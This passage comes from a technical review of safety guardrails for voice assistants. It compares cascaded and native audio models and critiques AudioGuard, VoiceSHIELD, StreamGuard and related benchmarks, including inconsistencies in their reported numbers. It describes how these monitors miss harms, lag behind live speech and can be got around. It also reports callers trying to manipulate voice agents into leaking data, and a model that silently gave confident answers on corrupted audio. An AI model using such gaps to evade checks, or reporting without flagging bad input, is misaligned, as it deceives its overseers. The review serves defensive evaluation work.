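The cascades look much safer, but some of them use far larger language models. The fairest comparison is between Kimi-Audio and the cascade with Qwen3, because they are about the same size. They are four points apart in English, but with 256 requests per system, a gap of less than about nine points could be chance. The gap in Indian languages is far too large to be chance. But the two systems use different language models with different training, so this comparison doesn't show that the text stage caused the gap.

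The refusals also depended heavily on the instructions. When Jain and colleagues removed the instruction to refuse, refusal rates for the cascades with Gemma and Llama fell to about a quarter. A low refusal rate doesn't always mean that harm would follow. Qwen2.5-Omni filled in a tool's details correctly in less than 2% of ordinary English tasks, so many of the harmful actions it failed to refuse would probably have failed anyway. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) uses a better measure of harm because it counts unsafe answers separately from missing refusals.

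To isolate the effect of the architecture, researchers have to use the same language model in both designs. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) does this for general tasks, though not for safety. The speech model Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its matched cascade, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. The cascades did better in background noise. So whether a model takes in audio directly doesn't by itself predict much about its answers.

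None of these refusal tests added an external text filter, although filtering is the main safety advantage that ElevenLabs claims for its design. The tests support the narrower conclusion that today's native models refuse plainly harmful requests about as well in speech as in text.

### Recognition errors, accents and tone

Recognition errors have different consequences in the two designs. In a cascade, the filter and the language model receive the same text. If the recogniser writes "fifteen" for "fifty," the filter still checks the request that the model answers, but the answer may be dangerous if the caller asked about fifty tablets.

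Transcription errors are more common in some languages than in others. When Jain and colleagues replaced Whisper's transcripts with the correct text, the cascades' accuracy in filling in tool details rose by at least 24% in the Indian languages other than Hindi. A recogniser made for Indian languages recovered roughly half of the loss in most of them, so developers can fix part of the problem by choosing a better recogniser. They also need a filter that works in the caller's language. Cloudflare lists eight supported languages for Llama Guard, whereas Kim says Eleven Realtime supports more than 90, so a developer who combined the two would have no supported filter for most of Eleven Realtime's languages.

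The evidence on accents is thin. Wang and colleagues transcribed their synthetic test clips with Whisper and discarded those with more than 5% of words wrong. They discarded 9.2% of clips in African English and 6.8% in Indian English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% across varieties of Chinese. The synthesiser may have caused some of these errors by mispronouncing words.

Text can also protect people with an accent, because it leaves the accent out. In another part of *VoxSafeBench*, two voices read the same script and the model had to choose between the speakers, for example by saying which was more suitable or competent. On questions about competence in English, Gemini 3 Pro stayed neutral in 53% of spoken cases when words described the difference between the people, but in only 4% when their voices or the background sounds conveyed it. The questions didn't offer a neutral answer, and adding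 one raised the average neutral rate across models from 2.8% to only 14.3%. A cascade would turn both readings into the same text if the recogniser got them right, so its language model couldn't favour one voice. The language model also can't guess a caller's income or health from their voice, because it receives only text.

However, a cascade that passes on only a transcript cannot detect danger when the only sign of it is in the voice. Wang and colleagues tested models on requests that sound risky only because of who is speaking, such as a child asking how to use a power drill. Native models receive the child's voice, but most made little use of it. GPT-4o-Audio answered every child as if an adult had asked, and Gemini 3 Pro took the voice into account in only 40% of cases. When the researchers added a written note that the speaker was a child, Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose to 85%.

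This suggests that a cascade with a separate voice detector could do better than a native model on its own if the detector wrote what it found into the transcript. The 85% depends on the note always being correct, and a real detector would make mistakes. A note also helped much less with angry speakers, where Gemini 3 Pro improved from 16% to 32%. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* attributes this weakness to training rather than architecture, so future native models may make better use of what they receive.

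The tone of the reply matters too. ElevenLabs' *Cascaded vs Fused Models* explains that in its newer cascades, the language model sends the synthesiser directions for delivery, such as "reassuringly" or "with urgency." Because these directions are text, a filter could check them along with the words and block a seductive delivery in a children's homework app. ElevenLabs doesn't say that its guardrails do this, and the synthesiser may not follow the directions exactly.

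### Which design suits which use

ElevenLabs argues that native models, which it calls "fused," have no inspectable layer and that full-duplex ones are very hard to guard. The company sells the alternative, and it overstates the case. OpenAI supplies transcripts for its native models, developers can hold back an answer in the Realtime API, and a text filter can check the tasks that GPT-Live delegates. The cascade does, however, offer an earlier and more reliable place to check.

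That makes the cascade the better choice for refunds, disputed charges and appointment reminders, where the wording has to be right and a flat tone does little harm. It also suits companies that must explain afterwards why an agent said something, provided they log the spoken progress remarks.

A transcript is nearly useless for pronunciation lessons because a good recogniser writes the intended word even if the learner says it badly. A native model has an advantage here, as does a hybrid that passes acoustic features to the language model and uses a separate synthesiser. ElevenLabs itself suggests such a hybrid for this use.

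ElevenLabs recommends its cascade for healthcare receptionist agents that judge how urgent a call is. This recommendation is harder to accept, because slurred speech may be the most important thing about such a call, and a transcript might not show it. In *VoxSafeBench*, Gemini 3 Pro responded appropriately to slurred speech in 76% of cases. A clinic that wants the control a cascade gives should add a check on the caller's audio. One that prefers a native model should still require approval before the agent books or cancels anything.

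For companion apps, ElevenLabs suggests native models because an expressive voice matters and "compliance requirements are minimal." The first reason is convincing, but the second is not, since emotional reliance is most likely to develop in these apps. Filters that check single replies will miss that reliance in either design, so a companion app needs someone to review whole conversations over weeks.

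## AudioGuard: combining a sound detector with a transcript filter

Suppose a child asks a voice assistant how to replace a ceiling light bulb, and an adult asks the same question in the same words. The adult should get instructions, and the child should hear that this is a job for a grown-up. A filter that receives only the transcript can't treat the two differently. The proof is short:

1. Let T(x) be the transcript of a recording x. A transcript filter f gives the verdict f(T(x)).
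2. The child's recording a and the adult's recording b have the same transcript, so T(a) = T(b).
3. Therefore f(T(a)) = f(T(b)), because f receives the same input both times.

If the correct verdicts differ, the filter gets at least one of them wrong, however well it is trained. Randomizing its verdict doesn't help, because a filter that blocks this transcript with probability p is wrong about the adult with probability p and about the child with probability 1 − p, and these always add up to 1.

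How often this matters depends on the task. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* defines "acoustic surplus" as the information the audio contains about the correct answer minus the information the transcript contains about it. If half of the people who ask about the light bulb are children, the two verdicts are equally likely given the words alone. The transcript then contains 0 bits about the correct verdict and the audio contains 1 bit, so the surplus is 1 bit. A request for bomb-making instructions deserves the same verdict in any voice, so its surplus is zero and a transcript is enough.

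Real children also choose different words from adults, so a transcript may hint at the speaker's age, but only weakly. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, tested general-purpose models on 30-second classroom recordings of children aged about 8 to 11. Working from exact transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o each judged more than half of the children to be over 13. When given the recordings instead, Gemini made this mistake in 11.6% of its answers and GPT-4o in 2.5%.

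A transcript filter can't distinguish a wordless scream from silence, because the correct transcript of both is empty.

In practice, the recogniser may not leave the transcript empty. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found that the recogniser Whisper large-v3 produced words for 40.3% of 301,317 recordings without speech. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you." In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) found that the same recogniser produced words for 89.9% of 1,168 non-speech clips. Part of the gap may come from clip length. When Barański and colleagues cut or joined the same 200 sounds to different lengths, the rate was 11.6% at 10 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds.

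Both studies tried to exclude human voices, so neither shows how Whisper transcribes a scream. But if it transcribes both a scream and a slammed door as "thank you", the filter can't distinguish them and will pass both.

### From waveform to verdict

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, April 2026) describes a guardrail that gives the filter the missing input. The guardrail processes each recording along two paths in parallel, then combines the results with a rule.

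The first path, SoundGuard, works on the waveform. It uses an existing encoder designed to tell speakers apart, with a small network on top that Kang and colleagues trained. The network gives every label its own score between 0 and 1, so several can be high at once. The labels include "child," more than 6,000 public figures, and harmful sounds such as gunfire, distress, sexual sounds, forced entry, struggles and crashes. (Scoring every caller's voice for age and identity also raises privacy questions.)

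The other path, ContentGuard, is an ordinary transcript filter. Whisper large-v3 transcribes the recording, and a classifier called TextGuard scores the transcript for 15 kinds of risk, including fraud, self-harm and sexual content. Kang and colleagues built TextGuard by retraining Google's small language model Gemma 3. They converted training texts to speech and back so that the training data would include typical speech recognition errors. This raised TextGuard's accuracy on one test set from 0.902 to 0.936.

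A rule then joins the two sets of scores. Each rule r lists the sound labels and the content labels it needs, and it fires only if every one of them reaches its threshold:

s_k ≥ τ_k for every sound label k in r, and c_ℓ ≥ τ_ℓ for every content label ℓ in r

Here s_k is SoundGuard's score, c_ℓ is TextGuard's score and τ is the threshold for that label. The system goes through the rules in order of priority, and each one leads to an action: allow, block or review.

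Take a rule that blocks sexual content in a child's voice, with both thresholds at 0.5. The scores below are invented.

| Recording | Child's voice | Sexual content | Does the rule fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice, sexual words | 0.82 | 0.71 | Yes, so the system blocks it |
| Adult's voice, same words | 0.06 | 0.71 | No |
| Child's voice, homework question | 0.82 | 0.03 | No |
| Child's voice on a bad line, sexual words | 0.44 | 0.99 | No |

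The first two rows have the same transcript but get different verdicts, which the proof shows is impossible for a transcript filter. The last row shows a weakness of the rule: TextGuard's content score is close to 1, but the rule isn't triggered because the child score is just below the threshold. A recording that scored 0.5 on both would trigger it on much weaker evidence. A developer can reduce this weakness by adding a rule that sends a recording to a reviewer if the content score exceeds 0.95 and the child score exceeds 0.3. This requires no retraining because the rules are outside the models.

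The scores also apply to the whole recording, not to individual speakers. If a father makes a crude joke while his daughter talks in the background, the child score and the sexual score may both be high, and the rule then fires even though the child said nothing wrong. An operator might want the rule to fire in a children's app but not on a family phone call, and the rule can't distinguish the two.

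AudioGuard as published doesn't solve the light bulb problem. Changing a bulb falls into none of TextGuard's risk categories, so a rule could only use the child score and would flag everything a child says. The developer would first have to add a content category for tasks that are dangerous for children.

### How Kang and colleagues built the benchmark

To test the system, Kang and colleagues built AudioSafetyBench, which has 13,535 recordings in English. They used a language model to turn the published rules of more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, Zoom, Discord and Twitch, into a common list of risks. To make recordings that matched these risks, they took harmful sounds from public sources and sound libraries, cloned the voices of public figures, and synthesised speech in children's and adults' voices from scripts written by language models.

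The recordings represent four situations:

- a user speaks to an audio model
- a user uploads a voice sample for cloning
- a synthesiser produces speech for delivery
- a voice agent talks with a caller, so both sides need checking

The English set for testing content has 4,275 unsafe recordings and 4,275 "hard benign" ones, which contain something that could set off a false alarm, such as a siren in a film or a sensitive word in a lesson. Kang and colleagues also translated 1,350 examples into each of 16 other languages with Google Translate and synthesised them again.

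Three people checked the examples, and Kang and colleagues kept only those on which all three agreed. They report 100% agreement on the retained set, but this selection guarantees that figure and also removes the borderline cases that human moderators find hardest.

### Where the lead comes from

Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with five large audio models prompted to act as safety judges. The main score is joint accuracy, where a system gets credit only if it is right about both the sound and the content. For clips without speech, only the sound counts.

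| Test set | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 0.832 | 0.357 | 0.289 |
| AudioSafetyBench, non-speech sounds | 0.876 | 0.749 | 0.720 |
| AudioSafetyBench, recordings made with ElevenLabs voices | 0.890 | 0.732 | 0.400 |
| Four outside test sets (average) | 0.876 | 0.836 | 0.823 |
| All seven (average) | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.672 |
| Time per recording | 1.423 s | 3.245 s | 2.542 s |

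AudioGuard leads Gemini 3 by 13 points overall. The lead is only 4 points on other researchers' test sets but averages 25 points on AudioGuard's own benchmark. The speech set alone accounts for about half of the overall lead.

On the speech set, Kang and colleagues also scored each system's judgment of whether the words alone were safe. Gemini 3 scored 0.934 and TextGuard 0.936, so the large gap in their joint accuracy comes from naming the voice.

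Identifying the speaker matters less for blocking than the joint score suggests. Kang and colleagues' examples include a public figure's voice combined with terrorist content. If a judge answered "unsafe, terrorism, unknown speaker" for such a recording, an operator would correctly block it, but the joint score would count the answer as wrong. Naming the speaker is essential only when the words would be acceptable in another voice. An operator needs to know how often each system would have allowed or blocked correctly, and how many of the mistakes were false alarms, but the published scores don't show either.

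Naming voices is also the task where the rivals were at the greatest disadvantage. SoundGuard learned from a list of public figures, which Kang and colleagues extended by hand. They don't say whether the same people appear in the test. The rivals were prompted to name the celebrity or write "Child" or "Unknown Speaker." But OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice, and its later audio models may do the same. Kang and colleagues accepted answers only in a fixed two-line format, so they presumably counted refusals as errors. They don't report how often the rivals refused.

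The prompt had no suitable field for non-speech sounds. Its fields covered the speaker and one of 15 content categories, such as weapons or violence, so a model that recognised breaking glass as a burglary had no obvious place to report it.

A comparison with a model trained as a guardrail would have been fairer. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had described such a model two months earlier. It was trained on 181,000 samples of text, images, video and audio, but Kang and colleagues didn't include it. Even that comparison would favour AudioGuard unless someone first retrained the other model on AudioSafetyBench's categories.

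The benchmark's unsafe recordings are also a skewed sample. Kang and colleagues kept an unsafe candidate only if ordinary transcript moderation had failed to flag it. This makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it means the benchmark can't show how much harm transcript moderation misses in practice. If a transcript filter caught 900 of 1,000 unsafe recordings, the benchmark would contain only the other 100. If AudioGuard then caught 83 of those, it would score 83%, but the operator's overall catch rate would rise from 90% to 98.3%, a worthwhile gain of about 8 points.

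### Numbers that contradict each other

Some of the published scores contradict each other. If a system has to get both the sound and the content right, its joint accuracy can't be higher than its accuracy on either one. Yet in several places the joint score is higher than a separate score reported in the appendix. A dash means that Kang and colleagues didn't publish that score.

| System and test set | Sound only | Content only | Joint |
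|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard, ElevenLabs voices | 0.790 | 0.959 | 0.890 |
| AudioGuard, Nemotron-Audio | – | 0.862 | 0.913 |
| Gemini 3, Nemotron-Audio | – | 0.723 | 0.900 |
| GPT-Audio, Nemotron-Audio | – | 0.605 | 0.894 |
| AudioGuard, speech | 0.832 | 0.936 | 0.832 |
| Gemini 3, speech | 0.357 | 0.934 | 0.357 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, speech | 0.235 | 0.523 | 0.235 |

The first four rows are impossible under the stated metric. Across all six systems and the four outside test sets, 9 of the 24 joint scores are higher than the content score for the same recordings. The other systems' content scores may come from transcripts and their joint scores from audio, which would explain some of these cases but not AudioGuard's, because AudioGuard's content path uses a transcript either way.

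The values in the last three rows are possible but very unlikely. On the speech set, joint accuracy equals sound accuracy for all six systems. Audio Flamingo 3 would have to have classified the content correctly in every recording where it got the voice right, even though it was wrong about the content in almost half of the set. If the two kinds of error were independent, its joint accuracy would be about 0.12. The same column of numbers was probably put in both tables by mistake.

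For non-speech sounds, the joint score should equal the sound score because no other component counts toward it, but Gemini 3 scores 0.749 in one table and 0.573 in the other. AudioGuard's scores in the two tables nearly match, at 0.876 and 0.875, but the text gives 0.815.

These errors don't seem to change the ranking. If we lower every impossible joint score to the highest value the appendix allows, AudioGuard's average falls from 0.871 to 0.850 and Gemini 3's from 0.740 to 0.690. But the size of the lead is unreliable, and someone should rerun the evaluation before a company bases a purchase on it.

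The non-speech score ignores content, so it wouldn't register a false alarm caused by an invented transcript. Barański and colleagues found obscene sentences among the text Whisper invented. If Whisper invented one while transcribing the sound of a vacuum cleaner, TextGuard might flag the recording, but AudioGuard would still get full credit for finding no harmful sound.

Developers can reduce such inventions by removing non-speech audio before transcription. In Barański and colleagues' tests on speech with other sounds added before or after it, a good voice activity detector lowered the rate from 21.3% to 0.2%. This would suit AudioGuard, since SoundGuard would still receive the full recording. Retraining the recogniser to output nothing when nobody is speaking is riskier. Zolkepli tested a version retrained this way, and it produced words during silence in 16.7% of clips, down from 61.9%.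 But it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the standard model, so a transcript filter that relied on it would miss more threats.

### Noise, languages and manipulated audio

When Kang and colleagues mixed background noise into the speech set, AudioGuard's joint accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.793. They used only ten noise recordings, so a busy street or a bad phone line could lower accuracy further.

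Other languages are a bigger problem. Kang and colleagues trained TextGuard only on English and measured it with F1, a score that combines precision and recall. It scored 0.862 in English, 0.692 in French, 0.621 in Chinese and 0.562 in Hindi. TextGuard beats the untrained Gemma model in all 17 languages, as Kang and colleagues emphasise, but untrained Gemma scored 0.657 in English, so speakers of most other languages get less protection from TextGuard than English speakers would get from untrained Gemma. Any rule that needs a content score has the same weakness, even if SoundGuard recognises a child's voice equally well in every language.

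On two outside collections of deliberately manipulated audio, AudioGuard scored 0.893 and 0.953, compared with 0.862 and 0.900 for Gemini 3.

### Can one large audio model do the whole job?

The obvious alternative to AudioGuard is to ask a large audio model whether a recording is safe. Other research also suggests that this works less well than one might expect, for reasons that don't depend on AudioSafetyBench, even though the model has access to the words and the voice together and needs no separate detectors or rules.

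In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) made 24,000 unsafe versions of 100 harmless spoken dialogues by replacing one turn at a time with something unsafe, at five levels of severity. Each judge rated the safety of a dialogue from 0 to 1. For each level, they measured how far the judge's average rating dropped compared with the harmless dialogues, and they took the smallest of the five drops as the judge's sensitivity.

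The most sensitive judge was Llama, a text model that received perfect transcripts and no audio. It reached a sensitivity of 0.457, compared with 0.280 for Audio Flamingo 3, the best of the three audio models in the main comparison. Adding the audio to the transcript made no difference for Audio Flamingo 3. This shows that giving a judge the audio doesn't automatically make it better, though it isn't a fair test of tone, because most of the harm was in the words by design.

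Llama's advantage also depended on the transcript. Its sensitivity fell to 0.282 with Whisper's best transcripts, even though they got only about 2% of the words wrong in the unsafe turns. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that a few words carry most of the evidence of harm, so even a few errors can remove it. This supports Kang and colleagues' decision to train TextGuard on imperfect transcripts.

Changing the wording of the prompt changed sensitivity by up to 0.4, nearly as much as the best score itself. Kang and colleagues used a single prompt for all the competing systems, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap considerably.

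A judge may also recognise a danger and do nothing about it. In their tests with children's voices, Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult:

| Model | Recognised the child when asked | Took the child into account when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.5% | 0.0% |

This is the best argument for AudioGuard's design. The rule always applies once SoundGuard's score passes the threshold, whereas a large model may not use what it has recognised. The table also casts doubt on the speech scores in AudioSafetyBench. Qwen3-Omni scored only 0.245 there, although it can evidently recognise a child's voice when the question is simple. The celebrities, the prompt or the answer format probably explain much of the difference.

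Harmful background sounds are harder for these models. Wang and colleagues mixed sexual sounds into ordinary statements and asked the models whether each recording was suitable for its purpose. Across seven variants, the models answered correctly for 46.9% of the unsafe recordings and 90.8% of the harmless ones. When asked directly about the sound, the best model scored 55.5% and people scored 97.5%. So Kang and colleagues are probably right that non-speech sounds need their own detector, even if their benchmark exaggerates the difference.

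### How reliable is a child's voice as a signal?

Much of AudioGuard's value depends on SoundGuard's "child" label, but Kang and colleagues don't report a separate test of that label on recordings of real children. The children's voices in their benchmark are synthetic, so a detector could learn to recognise synthetic voices and do worse on real children.

Stewart and colleagues did use recordings of real children, though they tested general-purpose models and not SoundGuard. All the children were under 13, and the models placed them over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their answers, depending on the model and the recording. Cutting the classroom recordings from 30 seconds to 6 raised the error rate from 2.5% to 42.5% for GPT-4o and from 11.6% to 15.5% for Gemini. The study had no adult speakers, so it didn't measure how often the models would mistake a woman with a high voice for a child.

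Some failures had nothing to do with the models' ability. A faulty software library encoded the audio twice, so Gemini received unreadable data. Without reporting a problem, it estimated the average age of children between 5 and 10 as 36.8 and described their voices as mature and resonant. OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o's audio preview with gpt-audio during the study, and the new model refused every question about whether a child was over 13 or over 18.

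A guardrail could fail in the same way. If SoundGuard received corrupted audio, it would still produce a full set of scores, and all of them might be low enough to pass. Operators should regularly send a few known recordings, including one of a child, through the whole system and raise an alarm if the scores change.

### Is 1.4 seconds fast enough?

AudioGuard took 1.423 seconds, slower than Gemma 3 (0.823) and Audio Flamingo 3 (1.042). Kang and colleagues' claim that it is substantially faster than its rivals is therefore true only of Gemini 3, GPT-Audio and Qwen3-Omni. The times for the two commercial models, Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio, aren't directly comparable with AudioGuard's because they include sending the recording over the internet and waiting for a company's server, while AudioGuard ran on a local graphics card.

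Kang and colleagues also don't give the length of the recordings, so the figure is hard to apply to a live call. Cutting the audio into shorter pieces may not help much, because Whisper pads every input to 30 seconds.

If a turn-based assistant held its reply until AudioGuard had checked the user's request, each reply would start 1.4 seconds later. Google gives a response time of 0.39 seconds for Gemini 4 Live, and for a model that fast the wait would grow to 1.8 seconds. Users would notice, but they waited longer for ChatGPT's old cascade.

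Checking the assistant's own speech while it plays is harder. Suppose the system cuts the speech into three-second pieces and the assistant speaks 15 characters per second. The verdict on each piece arrives 1.4 seconds after the piece ends. By then the user has heard up to 66 characters, 45 from the piece and 21 during the check. That is about twice as many as in the earlier example for OpenAI's output guardrail, and enough for a complete harmful sentence.

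Capacity is also a problem, because a graphics card that checks one piece at a time can handle only two live conversations. Each 3-second piece takes 1.423 seconds to check. If the system instead started a new check every second, to catch phrases split between pieces, the card could not keep up with even one conversation. Processing several pieces together would help, but Kang and colleagues don't report testing this.

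Stewart and colleagues' results suggest that short pieces of audio also make it harder to recognise a child. A developer could carry the child score over from one piece to the next, so that it is based on a minute of speech by the time a harmful phrase occurs. But if a parent takes the phone, the old score would apply to the wrong person, so the system would also need to detect when the speaker changes.

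SoundGuard may be able to act sooner than the full system because it doesn't need a transcript. A rule that uses only sound, such as one for gunfire or a restricted voice, could trigger while Whisper is still transcribing. Kang and colleagues publish only the total time, so how much sooner it could act is unknown.

AudioGuard is better suited to uses where nobody is waiting for an answer. A cloning service can take 1.4 seconds to check an uploaded voice sample, and a podcast platform can take far longer to check a new episode. A safety check for live conversation should still consider voice and words together, but it needs a streaming classifier that can judge the words before the sentence ends.

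## VoiceSHIELD and StreamGuard: deciding before a sentence ends

AudioGuard takes about 1.4 seconds per recording, which is too slow to check live speech as it plays. Some developers have tried to make the audio check faster, while others check the text of a reply word by word as the model writes it. Both approaches produce many more verdicts per call, so false alarms become a bigger problem.

### One encoder for the transcript and the verdict

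In March 2026 the company Emvo released a small model that transcribes a caller's speech and classifies it as safe or malicious. "Malicious" here means that the caller is trying to manipulate a voice agent or get confidential data out of it. The model doesn't look for signs of self-harm, and it doesn't check what the agent says. Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, describe how it works:

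1. The software pads or cuts the recording to 30 seconds.
2. The encoder of the speech recogniser Whisper-small turns it into 1,500 lists of numbers, one for every 20 milliseconds.
3. The model averages these lists into a single one, h = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) / T, where e_t is the list for frame t and T is the number of frames.
4. A small network turns h into a probability that the speech is malicious.
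5. Whisper's decoder writes the transcript from the same encoder output, in parallel with steps 3 and 4.

Ranjan and colleagues trained only the small network in step 4, which has 0.13 million of the model's 88.6 million parameters. The classifier doesn't use the transcript, so a misheard word there can't change its verdict.

| Hardware | Verdict | Verdict and transcript |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, a fast graphics card | 45–60 ms | 180–220 ms |
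| RTX A4000, a mid-range card | 90–120 ms | 280–350 ms |
| Apple M2 Pro, without a graphics card | 250–300 ms | 600–700 ms |

Ranjan and colleagues estimate that a separate recogniser and text moderator would take 250–320 milliseconds, although their figures for the two parts (180–220 for the recogniser and 50–100 for the moderator) add up to 230–320. They don't name the hardware, but the recogniser's time matches the RTX 4090 row, so the fair comparison is probably with 45–60 milliseconds. That would save about a fifth of a second per turn, which is useful in a product that answers in 0.39 seconds.

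### What the 99.16% accuracy rests on

The test set had 647 safe clips and 300 malicious ones. VoiceSHIELD raised one false alarm and missed seven malicious clips, which gives an accuracy of 939 / 947 = 99.16% and an F1 of 0.9865. A model that labeled every clip safe would get 68% accuracy, although Ranjan and colleagues call the set balanced.

The arithmetic is right, but the test was probably easy. Voice actors recorded the clips in a studio, and the published examples of safe speech are requests for the weather, a timer, a reminder and a joke. A useful test would include callers who have really forgotten a password, because they use many of the same words as an impostor. Ranjan and colleagues also don't say whether any actor's clips appear in both the training and test data. If so, the model was tested on voices it had already been trained on.

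They also didn't run a text classifier on transcripts of the same clips. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the sound helped or the encoder mostly picked up the words.

The errors suggest that real calls would be harder. Four of the seven missed clips had loud background noise, two lasted less than two seconds, and one used an approach missing from the training data. The false alarm was a speaker with a non-native accent whose speech overlapped with someone else's. (The noisy clips also contradict the statement that all test recordings were of studio quality with minimal noise.)

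Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The headline miss rate of 2.33% is reported for the default threshold of 0.2, but a second table lists 2.00% at that threshold and 2.33% at 0.5. Two other miss rates in that table, 1.55% and 5.56%, can't come from 300 clips, because neither equals a whole number of clips.

### A fast verdict on a finished clip

The delays in the table are counted from when the model has the full recording. The average clip lasted eight seconds, so a typical verdict came about 8.1 seconds after the speaker began. That delay works for a turn-based assistant, which can hold its answer for another tenth of a second.

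The model can run on an incomplete clip because the software pads anything shorter than 30 seconds, so a developer could run it every second on whatever the caller has said so far. But Ranjan and colleagues trained and tested it only on complete clips, and two of the clips it missed were very short, which suggests it may be less reliable on partial speech.

The averaging in step 3 is also a problem. If a caller talks harmlessly for 18 seconds and then says something malicious for two, the malicious part makes up only a tenth of the speech being averaged. Ranjan and colleagues see playing down brief events as an advantage, because they expect malice to show in sustained patterns, but it is a drawback for a guardrail that should react to the latest few words. So although VoiceSHIELD is fast, it isn't a streaming classifier.

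### Flagging a reply token by token

Streaming classifiers do exist for text. Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a language model with two small classifiers attached to its last layer, one for the user's request and one for the assistant's reply. The request goes to the assistant and the guard at the same time, and the surrounding software can stop the conversation if the guard flags the request. If the conversation continues, the guard labels each token of the reply safe, controversial or unsafe as the assistant produces it. It keeps its internal state between tokens, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole reply each time. The check in OpenAI's Agents SDK, by contrast, runs every 100 characters.

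Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, call this approach boundary detection. The training data marks the point at which each reply becomes unsafe, labeling everything before it as safe and everything after it as unsafe or controversial. Finding this boundary takes a lot of work, and the guard learns to react only after the reply has passed it.

Their own model, StreamGuard, forecasts where the reply is heading. For a request x and the first t tokens of a reply, y₁…y_t, it estimates

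V(x, y₁…y_t) = the average harm of the complete reply, over its likely continuations

To create the training targets, Kavumba and colleagues had four language models each write four continuations of every unfinished reply. A safety model scored the 16 results from 0 to 1, and the average became the target. Suppose a reply begins, "The easiest way to get into her account without her noticing is". It contains no instructions yet, so a boundary detector may pass it. If 12 of the 16 continuations score 1 and the rest score 0, StreamGuard is trained to give this opening a risk score of 0.75.

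The forecast can also be wrong about the actual reply, which might have ended with "to ask her first, because anything else is illegal." According to *FreoStream* (2026), a paper on another streaming guard, such systems can't see the rest of the text, so they block sensitive but harmless replies and are easier to get around.

### How often the guards act in time

Kavumba and colleagues tested timing on 813 unsafe replies in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. They counted a flag as on time if it came before the end of that sentence. Both guards had to flag two tokens in a row before it counted, and Qwen3Guard-Stream ran in its strict mode, where "controversial" counts as unsafe. The results for the versions with 8 billion parameters were:

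| Measure | Qwen3Guard-Stream | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged on time | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Flagged late | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Missed | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| F1 in the timing test | 95.9 | 97.5 |
| Average F1 on six other test sets of replies | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| False alarms on harmless replies that resemble unsafe ones | 4.6% | 4.5% |

The high F1 scores in the timing test don't measure false alarms, because every reply in it was unsafe. A guard that flagged everything would score 100. The six mixed test sets give a better idea of overall quality, and StreamGuard leads there by 1.5 points. Its lower miss rate in the timing test amounts to about 24 more replies caught out of 813, which is a real but modest improvement. StreamGuard also learned from the verdicts of another Qwen3Guard model, so it probably makes some of the same mistakes.

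Kavumba and colleagues could make StreamGuard act earlier or later by changing how they combined the 16 scores:

| Training target | On time | Missed | False alarms on harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of the 16 scores | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest of the 16 scores | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

The cautious version in the last row makes a poor trade-off. Compared with the average, it avoids 4 false alarms per 1,000 of these harmless replies but flags 101 fewer unsafe replies per 1,000 on time.

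In a voice product, an "on time" flag may also protect the listener less than the term suggests. A 75-character sentence takes five seconds to say. If the model generates text at speaking pace and the guard flags the last word, the flag still counts as on time, but the listener has heard almost the whole sentence. If the model generates text four times as fast, the sentence is complete after 1.25 seconds, when the listener has heard about 19 characters. In 91% of the test replies, the marked sentence was the first one, so there was no earlier sentence during which the text could get ahead of the speech.

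The guards cause almost none of this delay. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, while speech produces a token only about every 270 milliseconds, assuming four characters per token. The delay depends mainly on how many words a guard needs before it can recognise the harm.

*SentGuard* (2026) holds back each sentence of a text reply until it passes the check, while the model writes the next one. Doing this in speech delays the audio, as holding back segments does in GPT-Live. For the 75-character sentence, the delay is 1.25 seconds plus the check time if the text runs ahead of the audio, or five seconds plus the check time if it doesn't.

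### Where a text guard fits in a voice system

Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard both take text as input, so in a voice system they can check a transcript or the text that a native model produces alongside its speech. Like any transcript filter, they miss tone and voice.

They are best suited to the assistant's side, where the text may arrive before the sound and has no recognition errors if the model writes it. The user's side is harder. Qwen's sample code assumes the user's input is complete before the reply starts, which isn't true of a full-duplex conversation. Kavumba and colleagues also tested requests only as complete texts. Neither guard's published scores cover partial spoken questions.

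### A scam detector that listens to the call

The closest audio equivalent from 2026 is StreamFraudNet, a phone scam detector presented in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026). It analyzes the sound of a call without a transcript. It splits the call into two-second chunks and scores each stretch of five chunks, so the first verdict comes after 10 seconds and a new one follows every two seconds. Each verdict is a weighted average of all the scores so far. Training required only one label for each whole call, fraudulent or legitimate.

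Vo and colleagues tested it on 320 scripted English calls with synthetic voices. Half of the calls were fraudulent. ROC-AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent call scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one.

| Audio heard | ROC-AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.953 | 0.865 |
| 20 seconds | 0.984 | 0.934 |
| 40 seconds | 0.990 | 0.947 |
| 60 seconds | 0.996 | 0.966 |

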